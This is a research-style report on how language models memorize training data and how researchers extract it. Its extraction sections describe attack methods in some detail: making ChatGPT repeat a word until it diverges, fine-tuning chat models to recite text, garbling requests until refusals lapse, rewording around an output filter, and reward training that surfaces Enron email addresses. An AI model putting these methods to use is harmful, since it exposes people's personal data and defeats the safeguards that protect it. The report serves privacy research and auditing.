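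Measuring exposure requires the model's probabilities for strings the tester chooses, so outsiders usually can't do it on a closed chatbot and have to rely on the developer.

### Silenced secrets that a probe can still detect

*Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a study from May 2026, examines what remains in a model after an edit stops it from repeating a planted secret. Its main test model has only about 810,000 parameters. The researchers planted a sentence ending in a five-digit code and trained the model until it completed the sentence with a probability of 1.000. They then traced the recall to one of the model's 32 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

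One edit to that head cut the secret's probability to 3.5 in a million without harming the model's predictions on other text. A probe trained to tell memorized text from similar text still had an accuracy of 1.000. The researchers also tried five published unlearning methods, including training the model to refuse. Refusal training cut the secret's probability to about 1 in 24 million, and the probe's accuracy was still 1.000.

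This perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. The model had only one secret, so the probe had only one memorized example to recognize, and, as the researchers acknowledge, the setup itself pushes the score to its maximum. A second version of the model had nine secrets, which made the test fairer because the researchers could train the probe on eight and test it on the ninth. Editing the weights thought to store a fact cut recall from 97.8% to less than 0.01%, but the probe still scored 1.000.

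In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained the nine-secret model to imitate another model that had seen the same sentence openings but never a fixed ending. This reduced its recall to 0.003%. The probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the imitated model, which had never trained on the secrets, so some trace of them had survived. But the probe only detects that a passage was memorized. It doesn't recover the digits, which could in principle be gone while this trace remains.

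Further training was a more direct test of whether the digits remained. Training on the secret restored it after one to three steps, depending on which part of the model the researchers had edited. Without the same test on a model that had never seen the secret, it is unclear whether the edited model recovered the secret or learned it afresh. The two steps listed for the unedited model can't serve as that comparison, because that model already recalled the secret almost perfectly.

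Fifty steps of training on background text without the secret did not bring the secret back. In the same test, a model that started from random weights gave the secret a probability below 1.6%. This supports developers' limited claim that a silenced secret can stay silenced through some ordinary further training. It does not show that the secret is gone, or that a larger model would behave the same way.

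The study's own method trains a model so that the probe can't distinguish memorized text from ordinary text. At each layer, it changes only the direction in the hidden states that the probe uses and constrains the rest as little as possible. The researchers tried it on Pythia-70M, a small open model that had memorized software licenses and similar boilerplate. The method made each token of those passages about 26 times less likely on average, compared with about three times for refusal training, and did less damage to the model's other predictions.

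The method suppresses text efficiently, but it did not remove the trace. A newly trained probe got every held-out passage wrong at the last layer, so reversing its answers would make them all right. An auditor who reported only this probe's raw accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the erasure was complete. A second version of the method brought a simple probe close to chance in the middle layers, but more complex classifiers still reached 0.789 there, and the score at the last layer returned to 0.929.

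The researchers also added a secret to Pythia-70M by fine-tuning and tested it with a probe trained on text the model had memorized in its original training. The probe did no better than chance. This result comes from a single small model, but it suggests that a model may encode late additions differently from data learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Findings from experiments that plant secrets late, as Hu and colleagues did, may therefore not apply to secrets such as a phone number from the web, which usually enters during pretraining.

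### Planting data during pretraining

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted data during pretraining. They trained pairs of open models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair was trained only on the web text, and the other was also trained on planted material, including biographies of fictional people with birth dates, email addresses and long random identity codes. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and they deleted web documents that matched the planted text. The planted material made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

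The biographies left out serve as decoys. For models trained on 500 billion tokens, the table gives the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen planted biography than to a randomly chosen decoy. A score of 0.5 means that the model's probabilities don't distinguish planted biographies from decoys.

| Copies of the biography | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters, nothing planted |
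|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

A single copy left almost no detectable trace, while 64 copies were enough for near-perfect separation in the larger model. The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one to reach the same score. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Selvam (2025), in *PANORAMA*, found a similar effect of repetition when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on invented online profiles, with up to 25 copies of each text.

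Wei and colleagues planted the same material in different quarters of the training of 1-billion-parameter models and found that timing made a large difference. The finished model had not memorized material that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized more when the material appeared only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread over the whole run. Memorized strings can therefore fade if enough other training follows.

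Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger training set and placing it early. Their results support developers who say that removing duplicates and training on more text reduce memorization. The advice to place sensitive data early is less useful for privacy, since a developer who can find the data to move it could usually delete it.

A simple test can easily miss a memorized string, even in a model that nobody trained to refuse. When Wei and colleagues gave models the biography that preceded a random identity code, the models could produce the code. Given only the person's name, the models continued with a generic statement instead.

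The 8-billion-parameter model was better at giving personal details from a name alone when each copy of a biography was paraphrased differently than when all the copies were identical, at least for biographies with many copies. A real phone number often appears on pages with different wording, so tests that plant exact duplicates may understate what someone could learn by asking about a person by name.

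### The missing test of refusal training

No published study appears to have measured canary exposure before and after refusal training. The closest experiments each have limitations. Sweeney used small models and ranked each code against only 31 decoys. The refusal experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* gives the secret's probability but not its rank among other five-digit codes, so it can't show whether the true code was still more likely than the others. Wei and colleagues released pretraining runs but no version trained to refuse.

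Two studies that did not test random strings suggest that refusal training hides information rather than removing it. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares Qwen1.5 models that all received the same safety training, some of them after training on harmful material. The models refused at closely matched rates, but the earlier training generally remained visible in their hidden states. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that refusals of sensitive cultural questions rose with safety training, while the answers that models still gave did not become less accurate. Selection could explain part of this accuracy result, since a model that refuses the questions it would have got wrong will look more accurate on the rest.

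The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with Wei and colleagues' models. A tester could train both models in a pair on the same refusal examples, with no planted codes included, and compute each code's exposure before and after. Exposure would probably change little, because refusals contain no digits. This isn't certain, since the results on position in training show that later text can weaken a model's memory of a string even when the text is unrelated to it. But that weakening took place over tens of billions of tokens, and refusal training normally uses far less text.

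Developers who train a model to refuse don't yet have direct evidence from canaries that this also reduces memorization. They could get it by planting canaries in the training data before pretraining and publishing the canaries' exposure at each later stage.

### Guessing or remembering

Canaries are artificial, so many researchers prefer to count how often a model reproduces real personal data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) does this for data such as email addresses and phone numbers, and finds that larger models with more training reproduce more of it. The strongest objection to such counts is that a model may produce a correct answer by guessing, without having memorized it.

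Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how much this matters. They gathered names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from a public collection of web text, and studied three models trained on it, with up to 13 billion parameters. For each item, they measured the cue, which is roughly the share of the answer that already appears in the prompt as an unbroken run. If the prompt contains a ten-digit fax number and the phone number differs only in its last digit, the cue is 0.9.

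In their first test, Luo and colleagues gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When they kept only prompts with a cue below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

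Asking by name worked even less often, recovering 0.06% of email addresses and less than 0.01% of phone numbers. About 80% of the recovered addresses were at Gmail, and most followed common patterns such as first name, dot, last name. The few recovered phone numbers were all in Russian, and the email address in each prompt already contained the digits.

The most persuasive evidence is that, given strong cues, the models also completed addresses and numbers that were not in their training data. As the cues got stronger, the probability the models gave to correct answers rose in much the same way whether or not the data had been used in training. Counting all these completions as leaks would overstate what the models had memorized.

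Luo and colleagues go further and conclude that cues explain previously reported leaks better than memorization does. Their evidence supports this for the models and prompts they tested, but they did not consider attackers who have the weights, or data added after pretraining. Their filter, which discards prompts with strong cues, also discards cases in which a model remembers an address it could have guessed. For example, a model may have memorized an address that appears on a thousand pages, even if the address follows the usual pattern, and the filter can't show whether it did.

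The rarity of most strings may also explain much of the result. Most phone numbers on the web probably appear on only a few pages, and biographies that Wei and colleagues planted once were barely distinguishable from decoys. The average could be near zero even if the model strongly memorized the few strings that appear many times. A near-zero average does support a developer's claim that asking a pretrained model for a randomly chosen person's phone number will almost always fail.

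In Luo and colleagues' first test, the success rate for email addresses rose from 0.23% in the smallest model to 1.08% in the largest. Larger models are better at both memorizing strings and completing patterns, so either ability could explain the increase.

Random canaries avoid the objection that a model could infer the secret from the prompt. The words "The random number is" contain no information about the nine digits that follow, so a model can rank the right number first only if it trained on that number or gets lucky, at odds of one in a billion. This holds whether or not the canary resembles real data. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) uses canaries that don't resemble ordinary identifiers to check whether defenses also protect less obvious personal details.

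For real data, decoys serve the same purpose. Suppose a model gives the right email address for 30 out of 1,000 real people. The tester invents 1,000 people whose addresses follow the same patterns and asks about them with the same prompts. If the model gets 28 of these right, guessing explains nearly all of the apparent leaks, but if it gets only one right, memorization explains most of them. A cutoff on cues would remove the predictable addresses from the test, while this comparison keeps them. The experiment that recovered Enron email addresses by training a model on harmless facts uses decoys for this reason.

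A canary shows how readily a model memorizes strings of a certain kind, but not whether it has memorized a particular person's number. Ranking the number itself can help show that. Carlini and colleagues computed the exposure of ten real social security and credit card numbers in models trained on Enron employees' emails. They extracted three, and the others had exposures of at least 10 bits, which a string the model never saw would reach only about once in a thousand cases. A developer who receives a deletion request could rank the person's phone number the same way against other numbers with the same area code, even if the model always refuses to give it.

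## Training text extracted from commercial chatbots

Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot can't normally use canaries, so they send it requests and look for memorized text in the replies. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) and recovered thousands of passages that ordinary use had not revealed. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) revises the study and adds a second attack.

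### Why ChatGPT looked safe

A simple way to look for memorized text is to give a model a few words from a web page and let it continue. A model that has only been pretrained treats the words as the start of a document and sometimes continues with memorized text. Nasr and colleagues tried this on models with downloadable weights, using random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. Depending on the model, 0.03% to 1.4% of the tokens produced belonged to a run of at least 50 that exactly matched web text.

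The share was lowest, at 0.02%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT they tested. OpenAI also sold GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which it had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. That model's share was about 0.85%, some 40 times as high.

The figure could be low because the model had memorized little or because it seldom continued a user's text, and the test could not distinguish between these explanations. The chatbot's software places each message inside a dialogue, so the model writes a reply instead of continuing the text. OpenAI had probably also trained the model to refuse some requests for training data, as it had done with GPT-4.

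### How repetition broke the chat behavior

Nasr and colleagues then asked the model to repeat one word indefinitely. It did so several hundred times, then began writing unrelated text, a failure they call divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but some matched web pages word for word. The matching text made up about 3% of the tokens, 150 times the share in the earlier test.

Researchers suspect that repeating one word led ChatGPT to output training data because the repetition resembled the start of a new document. During pretraining, a special marker separates documents, and the model learns to disregard everything before it. In a smaller model, Llama 7B, repeating one word many times made part of the model's internal calculation more like its state at the start of a document. ChatGPT may likewise have behaved as if it were beginning a new web page, with no user to answer. The explanation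 is tentative because Llama 7B stopped repeating the word but did not produce any training data.

For $200 in usage fees, the attack recovered more than 10,000 different memorized passages. The 2025 version of the study reports 27,171, or less than a cent each. The longest passage had over 4,000 characters. Some words used in the attack were over 100 times as productive as others, so a tester who tried only a few unproductive words could have concluded that the model was safe.

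The attacker needs only query access and no knowledge of the training data, but can't choose which passages come out, so the attack is a poor way to look for one person's phone number. It worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on other commercial models. Nasr and colleagues report that it failed on GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but the memorized text in its output came from only 23 documents.

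### Checking the output against the web

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte substitute and built an index that could find any passage in it. They chose the 50-token threshold after looking for overlaps between the collections and news articles written after the collections were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

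This method misses memorized text from pages outside the collection. The researchers searched Google by hand for text from 494 outputs and found 150 on the web, but only 70 were in their collection.

The 2023 paper also reports a check of 15,000 outputs for personal information such as names, birthdays, phone numbers and home addresses. In 16.9% of the outputs, the researchers found such details and confirmed that they also appeared in the web collection. The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and email addresses, which a classifier found in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs. Both figures are shares of outputs produced under attack, so they don't measure how often ordinary users saw personal information or how many people's details appeared. On the number of people, the 2023 paper mentions only "dozens of individuals".

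Finding a short detail in nine terabytes of text doesn't prove that the model memorized it. Luo and colleagues showed that a model can guess an email address that follows a common pattern, and an invented phone number may happen to belong to somebody. The share of outputs with memorized personal data could therefore be somewhat below 16.9%. But the attack also recovered long random strings, including an exact bitcoin address, which no model could plausibly guess.

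### Memorized passages the chatbot failed to complete

Nasr and colleagues recovered passages that ChatGPT had certainly memorized, then tested whether the standard method would have found them. They took the 1,000 longest and gave the chat model each passage without its last 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the Instruct model completed 75% when given the same openings.

The standard method would have found no exact match for more than nine in ten of these passages, although the same model had already output them. The Instruct model is related to the chat model but isn't an earlier stage of it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chat training. Still, both models had memorized the same passages, which suggests that the text came from pretraining and survived later training.

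The 2025 version adds an attack for customers with fine-tuning access. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on 1,000 examples in which the reply continued a given opening, to restore the models' earlier behavior of continuing text. They then repeated the test with Wikipedia snippets. The table shows the share of tokens in long exact matches with web text, excluding matches with the fine-tuning examples.

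| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on general text | After fine-tuning on passages extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. In a separate test, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 correctly completed over 75% of known memorized passages that were not among their fine-tuning examples.

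Llama 2 allows a direct comparison, because Meta also released the model as it was before chat training. That version's share was 4.11%. Chat training reduced the share to zero in this test, but fine-tuning on other text brought part of it back, so the chat model still contained some memorized text. It is less clear why the share did not recover fully. Chat training may have weakened some of the memorized text, or the fine-tuning may not have fully restored the model's tendency to continue a document.

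These percentages measure how often a model recites training text, not how much it has memorized. In the same test, GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on extracted passages recited training text nearly seven times as often as the Instruct version, presumably because the examples trained it to favor memorized text.

### OpenAI's response

The researchers told OpenAI about the repetition attack on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. By November, OpenAI had begun to filter prompts that contained a single repeated token, according to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as a violation of its terms. The terms did not mention repetition, as Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* pointed out, but they did forbid automated data extraction.

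A prompt filter blocks one way of asking but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Nasr and colleagues write that OpenAI's patch stopped their particular attack but didn't fix the general problem of divergence. They expect the fine-tuning attack to be harder to prevent without significant changes to fine-tuning services.

In January 2024, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit in which the New York Times had shown ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI called this a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero", and suggested that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts and picked the best of many attempts (Fortune, 2024). The 0.02% figure supports the claim that recitation was rare in response to simple requests. But a developer could reduce that figure to zero and still have a model that had memorized a lot of text, as Llama 2 Chat shows. Nasr and colleagues also got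 a fine-tuned GPT-4 to reproduce parts of several New York Times articles. Ordinary users would not have fine-tuned the model, so this result doesn't answer OpenAI's complaint about manipulation, but it shows that the model had memorized the text.

### Whole books from newer chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues tested four newer commercial models in August and September 2025 and published the results in January 2026. They tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States. They chose mostly books that an open model was known to have memorized heavily, which made success more likely.

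In the first stage, the researchers gave the model the opening words of a book, usually part of its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent up to 10,000 randomly garbled versions of the instruction until one produced a rough match with the real text. In the second stage, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying more of the book's text. They stopped when the model refused, when its output indicated that the book had ended, or when they reached a limit on the number of requests.

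To score the output, a program lined it up with the book and joined matching runs that only a few differing words separated. It then discarded every joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining passages ÷ words in the book

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.5% of the words of *1984* (95,512 of 100,024). Retellings don't count toward recall. Asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and events, but almost none of the wording matched the book. The 100-word minimum for a match is also much stricter than the standard in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper on fine-tuning that restores book recall. That paper counts five-word matches, which Cooper considers too short to rule out coincidence.

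The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Garbled requests needed | Recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of second stage | Refused to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes, after the first chapter |

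A detailed table in the paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures than these headline ones, including 92.3% for Claude, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

Most other runs recovered far less, usually no more than 10% of a book. Claude reproduced nearly all of four books but only 0.1% of *Catch-22*. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models got past the first stage, as expected if the long matches came from memory.

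Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each of the four models and usually tested each book once, so the table does not rank the models. They say that their results don't show which model memorized most.

Refusal most clearly limited extraction from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused in every second-stage run. Among the other three models, only Grok 3 did so, in one run on *1984*. But GPT-4.1 sometimes accepted a request it had just refused, and the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. In an informal test, they also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, but they could not do so reliably through the developer interface. The 4.0% is therefore what one procedure extracted through one interface and does not measure how much of the book GPT-4.1 had memorized.

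These results support a developer's claim that refusal training makes extraction slower and less complete, but they undercut any claim that it prevents extraction by people with query access. Courts have begun to rule on memorized works, and whether an attacker had to work around a safeguard may matter in copyright cases, but it does not affect whether the model had memorized the text.

### Confusing open chat models

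The repetition attack depended on a quirk of one model, and later researchers looked for a more general cause. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, sent 500 repetition prompts to Llama 2 70B and measured how uncertain the model was about each next token. Uncertainty is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The model stopped repeating in 78% of cases. Before it produced memorized text, its uncertainty rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens.

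They based an attack on this observation. A program searches for a short string of odd tokens that keeps the model as uncertain as possible, and the model then continues the string. The search requires access to the model's weights because it uses the model's internal calculations. Of 500 outputs from Llama 2 70B before chat training, 22.2% contained an exact match of at least 50 tokens with public training data, compared with 0.2% for repetition prompts.

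Ko and colleagues first fine-tuned chat models on questions paired with answers to other questions, to weaken their chat training. They also bypassed the usual dialogue format.

| Chat model | Exact matches | Matches with up to 10 of 50 tokens different |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 2.8% | 10.6% |

The 18.8% and 10.6% extraction rates in the paper's summary include near matches. The rates for exact matches are about a third and a quarter as high, respectively.

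Confusion may also matter less than the paper suggests. On Llama 2 Chat without fine-tuning, the specially designed strings and random tokens each produced exact matches in 1.2% of outputs. With fine-tuning, the rates were 3.0% for the designed strings and 2.4% for random tokens, a difference of about three outputs in 500. Most of this model's gain seems to have come from the fine-tuning.

The results show that chat models from three Llama releases still contained memorized text that simpler attacks rarely or never recovered. Much of the recovered text was formal and highly structured, such as factual summaries and software descriptions. Ko and colleagues didn't report how much of it was personal, and they didn't test a commercial chatbot. They suggest that a version of the attack using random tokens might work where the provider sells fine-tuning and lets customers control the prompt format.

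### Why blocking exact matches is not enough

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text and can withhold it. Unlike refusal training, it does not change the model's weights. Ahmed and colleagues encountered such a filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model did not refuse to continue a book, but the service sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to documentation about reciting copyrighted material. The researchers reduced these blocks by changing their settings and rewording their requests.

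In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) studied an early commercial filter in GitHub's Copilot, which suggests computer code. Users could turn on the filter to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. It stopped Copilot from completing a famous routine in its original form. But when the request used French names for the variables, Copilot produced the same routine with French names, and the filter didn't block it.

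GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one. Each time the model chooses a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a short sequence on a list taken from the training data. If so, the model has to choose another. The list for 800 gigabytes of text took up only 1.6 gigabytes, partly because it left out sequences that occurred once.

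The filter worked as designed, but the models still leaked memorized text, even when nobody was trying to get around the filter. A model that could not write "and" might write "&" instead and continue the memorized passage. Other copies differed from the original only in spelling, punctuation or spacing. In a separate test without the filter, counting near copies as well as exact ones increased measured memorization by up to a factor of two.

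A model can space the digits of a phone number differently or write them out as words. An output filter can reverse such changes before it compares the text, or it can block everything that looks like a phone number, but that would also withhold the numbers of hospitals and shops. To block only certain people's numbers, the provider has to keep a list of them, which is also personal data. A provider can cite an output filter as evidence that its service will not print a particular number, but not as evidence that the model no longer encodes it.

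### From famous books to private strings

Extraction misses much of the text a model has memorized, even in models without refusal training. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model without chat training, and compared the output with passages that other researchers had shown the model could complete. They recovered only about a third of those passages.

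The tested models also go out of date quickly. OpenAI has replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in ChatGPT, and newer models have succeeded all four from the book study as their makers' main products. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was gone from Anthropic's chat interface by November 29, 2025. On December 9, Ahmed and colleagues found that their procedure still worked on some of the systems, but they did not say which. The public can no longer query a model once it is withdrawn, though everyone who downloaded the Llama models can still use them. A withdrawn model's successor may have been trained on many of the same pages and needs its own test.

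A famous novel also differs from a private phone number in that its text appears in many places online, and anyone can supply the opening sentence and check the result. A stranger looking for a phone number usually has no such opening. Wei and colleagues' planted biographies suggest that most private strings that appear only once are probably safe from such attacks.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that each appeared in only one training document. A single document can repeat a string many times, so the model may have seen some of these passages more than once. People whose details recur many times on one page may therefore be at risk too. One ChatGPT output that Nasr and colleagues print is a person's email signature with contact details, which is the kind of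 text that can appear under every message in a public mailing-list archive.

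## Enron email addresses recovered after training on harmless facts

Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output memorized text by fine-tuning it to continue documents, but they had little control over whose text they got. In August 2026, other researchers reported that further training can also make it easier to extract particular people's email addresses, even when the training examples contain no personal data and are unrelated to email. They used three open models whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The addresses came from the Enron emails, which are publicly available and probably in many models' training data.

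### A reward for correct answers

The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits questions whose answers a program can check. Developers mostly use it to improve models' reasoning. Here, the researchers trained the model on 1,052 factual questions. The model wrote several answers to each question, and a program scored them. An answer that contained the correct fact scored 1, any other answer scored 0.1, and an empty reply scored 0. Training then made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the average for their question and less likely to give those that scored below it.

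Suppose the model answers a question about a river ten times and is right twice. Right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0.1, so the average is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.28. Training reinforces the two answers above the average and discourages the eight below it. If all ten answers are wrong, they all score the same and the question has no effect. The model never sees the correct answer unless it writes it, so this kind of training mainly strengthens facts the model can already recall some of the time.

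The scoring also discourages refusals a little. "I don't know" gets 0.1, the same as a wrong answer, so it scores below the average whenever another answer to the same question is right.

### Two hundred addresses and a hundred decoys

The researchers then tested the models on the email addresses of 200 real people from the Enron archive. To rule out the pattern-based guesses that Luo and colleagues had found, they chose addresses that nobody could work out from the person's name. An invented example is an address beginning "mdelg47" for an employee called Maria Delgado.

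In the targeted test, the researchers gave the model a name and asked for that person's email address, phrasing the question five ways. This is roughly what someone looking for a particular person would do. In the open-ended test, they asked the model to list the Enron addresses it knew, as a spammer might.

For each question, the model wrote ten replies, and the researchers counted a success if the exact address appeared in any of them. This scoring magnifies small changes in the chance that a single reply contains the address. If that chance is 2%, the chance of at least one success in ten replies is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If it is 5%, the chance is about 40%. Even after a success, an attacker may not know which of the candidate addresses is right.

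The researchers also tested 100 decoys and report no successes on them. The true guessing rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a model that guessed right 3% of the time would miss all 100 about once in 20 tests.

### What the models gave up

The table shows the results of the targeted test, along with how often each model refused.

| Model | Addresses recovered before training | Addresses recovered after | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
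|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 10 of 200 (5.0%) | 86.33% | 81.20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 200 (5.0%) | 27 of 200 (13.5%) | 12.88% | 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 of 200 (15.5%) | 74 of 200 (37.0%) | 8.78% | 8.78% |

The open-ended test also showed a sharp rise.

After training on harmless facts, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 43 more addresses than before. The new training data contained none of them, and guessing at even a 3% success rate would account for only about six, so the model must have memorized most of them earlier. The Qwen3-8B result is much weaker evidence. Ten successes in 200 is not far above the rate of guessing that the decoys allow for, and the model started from only one address, so the ratio between the two counts means little. The researchers also list only one random seed, so each figure probably comes from a single training run, and a second run might have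 given somewhat different numbers.

The researchers conclude that the effect grows with model size. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models at 671 billion parameters, did gain the most addresses, but its proportional gain was the smallest. The models also come from two developers and have different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Even before the extra training, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave far more addresses than Luo and colleagues obtained by asking for people by name, a method that recovered 0.06% of email addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1 is about 50 times as large as their largest model and had ten tries at each question. The Enron archive is also an unusual source, because researchers have copied it for two decades and the same address can appear in thousands of messages.

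### Hard to recall, seldom refused

Fewer refusals explain little of the increase in recovered addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often after training as before, yet it gave more than twice as many addresses. In Qwen3.5-397B, the share of replies that were not refusals rose from 87.12% to 92.70%. If those replies had been no more accurate than before, the number of recovered addresses would have risen from 10 to about 11, but it rose to 27.

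Only Qwen3-8B refused often, and the same calculation for that model gives a rise from 1 address to about 1.4. Refusal is also less of an obstacle than a rate of 86.33% suggests, because scoring uses the best of ten replies. If the replies were independent, all ten would be refusals for only about 23% of questions. Refusals probably cluster on certain questions, so the true share is likely higher, but many questions must still have received at least one attempt at an answer.

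Most of the hidden addresses in the two larger models were therefore hard to recall rather than refused, since the models usually tried to answer and failed. Practice in recalling facts about the world probably raised the count by improving their recall of addresses too. The training may instead have raised it by changing how the models phrase answers, for example by making them give a specific address where they had previously replied in general terms.

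It is also unclear whether training exposed addresses that the original model would never have given in response to ordinary questions. An address with a 1% chance of appearing in each reply has only about a 10% chance of appearing in ten replies, but about a 95% chance of appearing in 300. The original model might have given some of DeepSeek-V3.1's 43 additional addresses if asked often enough. In that case, training only reduced the number of replies needed to extract them. Sampling several hundred replies per question from the original model would settle this.

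Refusal was hiding little in the two models with the clearest results, so the study is weaker evidence about refusal training than its design might suggest. The finding is also awkward for developers. A chatbot may rarely give out addresses because it recalls them poorly, and its developer may wrongly credit refusal training. Better refusal training would not keep the chatbot's recall poor.

### Why the usual checks would miss the change

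After retraining a model, developers usually check that it still refuses what it should and still performs well on standard tests, and DeepSeek-V3.1 would have passed both checks.

A refusal rate does not distinguish correct addresses from wrong ones, because neither is a refusal. If every address were equally easy to recall, DeepSeek-V3.1's best-of-ten scores would correspond to about 17 correct replies in 1,000 before training and 45 after. Wrong answers would fall from about 895 to 867, but refusals would stay at about 88, so a refusal test would not detect the change.

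Tests of ability don't detect the leaks because they include no questions about anyone's email address. The researchers found that performance held up on 60 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. With so few questions, the margin of error is around ten percentage points, so they can rule out only a large change. A longer exam would be more precise but would still miss the leaks. If it showed better factual recall, the developer would presumably count that as an improvement.

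To notice the leak, a developer has to test for memorized strings or canaries directly, before and after each round of training.

### When the new examples contain other people's data

Earlier attacks used training data that looked more like the secrets. In the Janus attack, which researchers described in 2023 and 2024, the attacker fine-tunes a model on personal data they already have, such as pairs of names and email addresses, and then asks it for other people's data. A company that sells fine-tuning could try to stop this by scanning customers' files for personal data, but that scan would not flag a file of factual questions like those in the Enron experiment.

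A customer can also expose people's data by accident. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as a model is fine-tuned on more and more email addresses. They inserted addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia articles, using each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the articles. At ten points during training, they gave the model 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched its continuations for the inserted addresses. They also ran experiments with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

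The model did not output some addresses soon after training on them, but did so later, after training on other people's addresses. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they observed. Late in training, it was more common than immediate memorization.

Whether an address became extractable depended partly on the text the model trained on after first seeing it. For four of these addresses, the researchers returned to the point where the model had first seen the address and continued training on different text, seven times each. The address became extractable in only about 36% of these runs. For 177 cases of assisted memorization, they then repeated the relevant stretch of training without any text that shared a name with the address. Only ten of the addresses became extractable.

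Adding more people's addresses to the training data had a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on the same addresses plus another 10%, and so on. The model trained on all the addresses was up to about 7.5 times as likely to output addresses from the first group as the model trained on that group alone.

These experiments can't fully separate memory from guessing. An address counted as extracted if it was in the training data and the model wrote it, so some successes may be guesses based on the company's usual address pattern. Such guesses would become more common as the model saw more addresses, and less common if the researchers removed text that shared the person's name. The August 2026 study avoids this problem by using addresses that don't follow from names.

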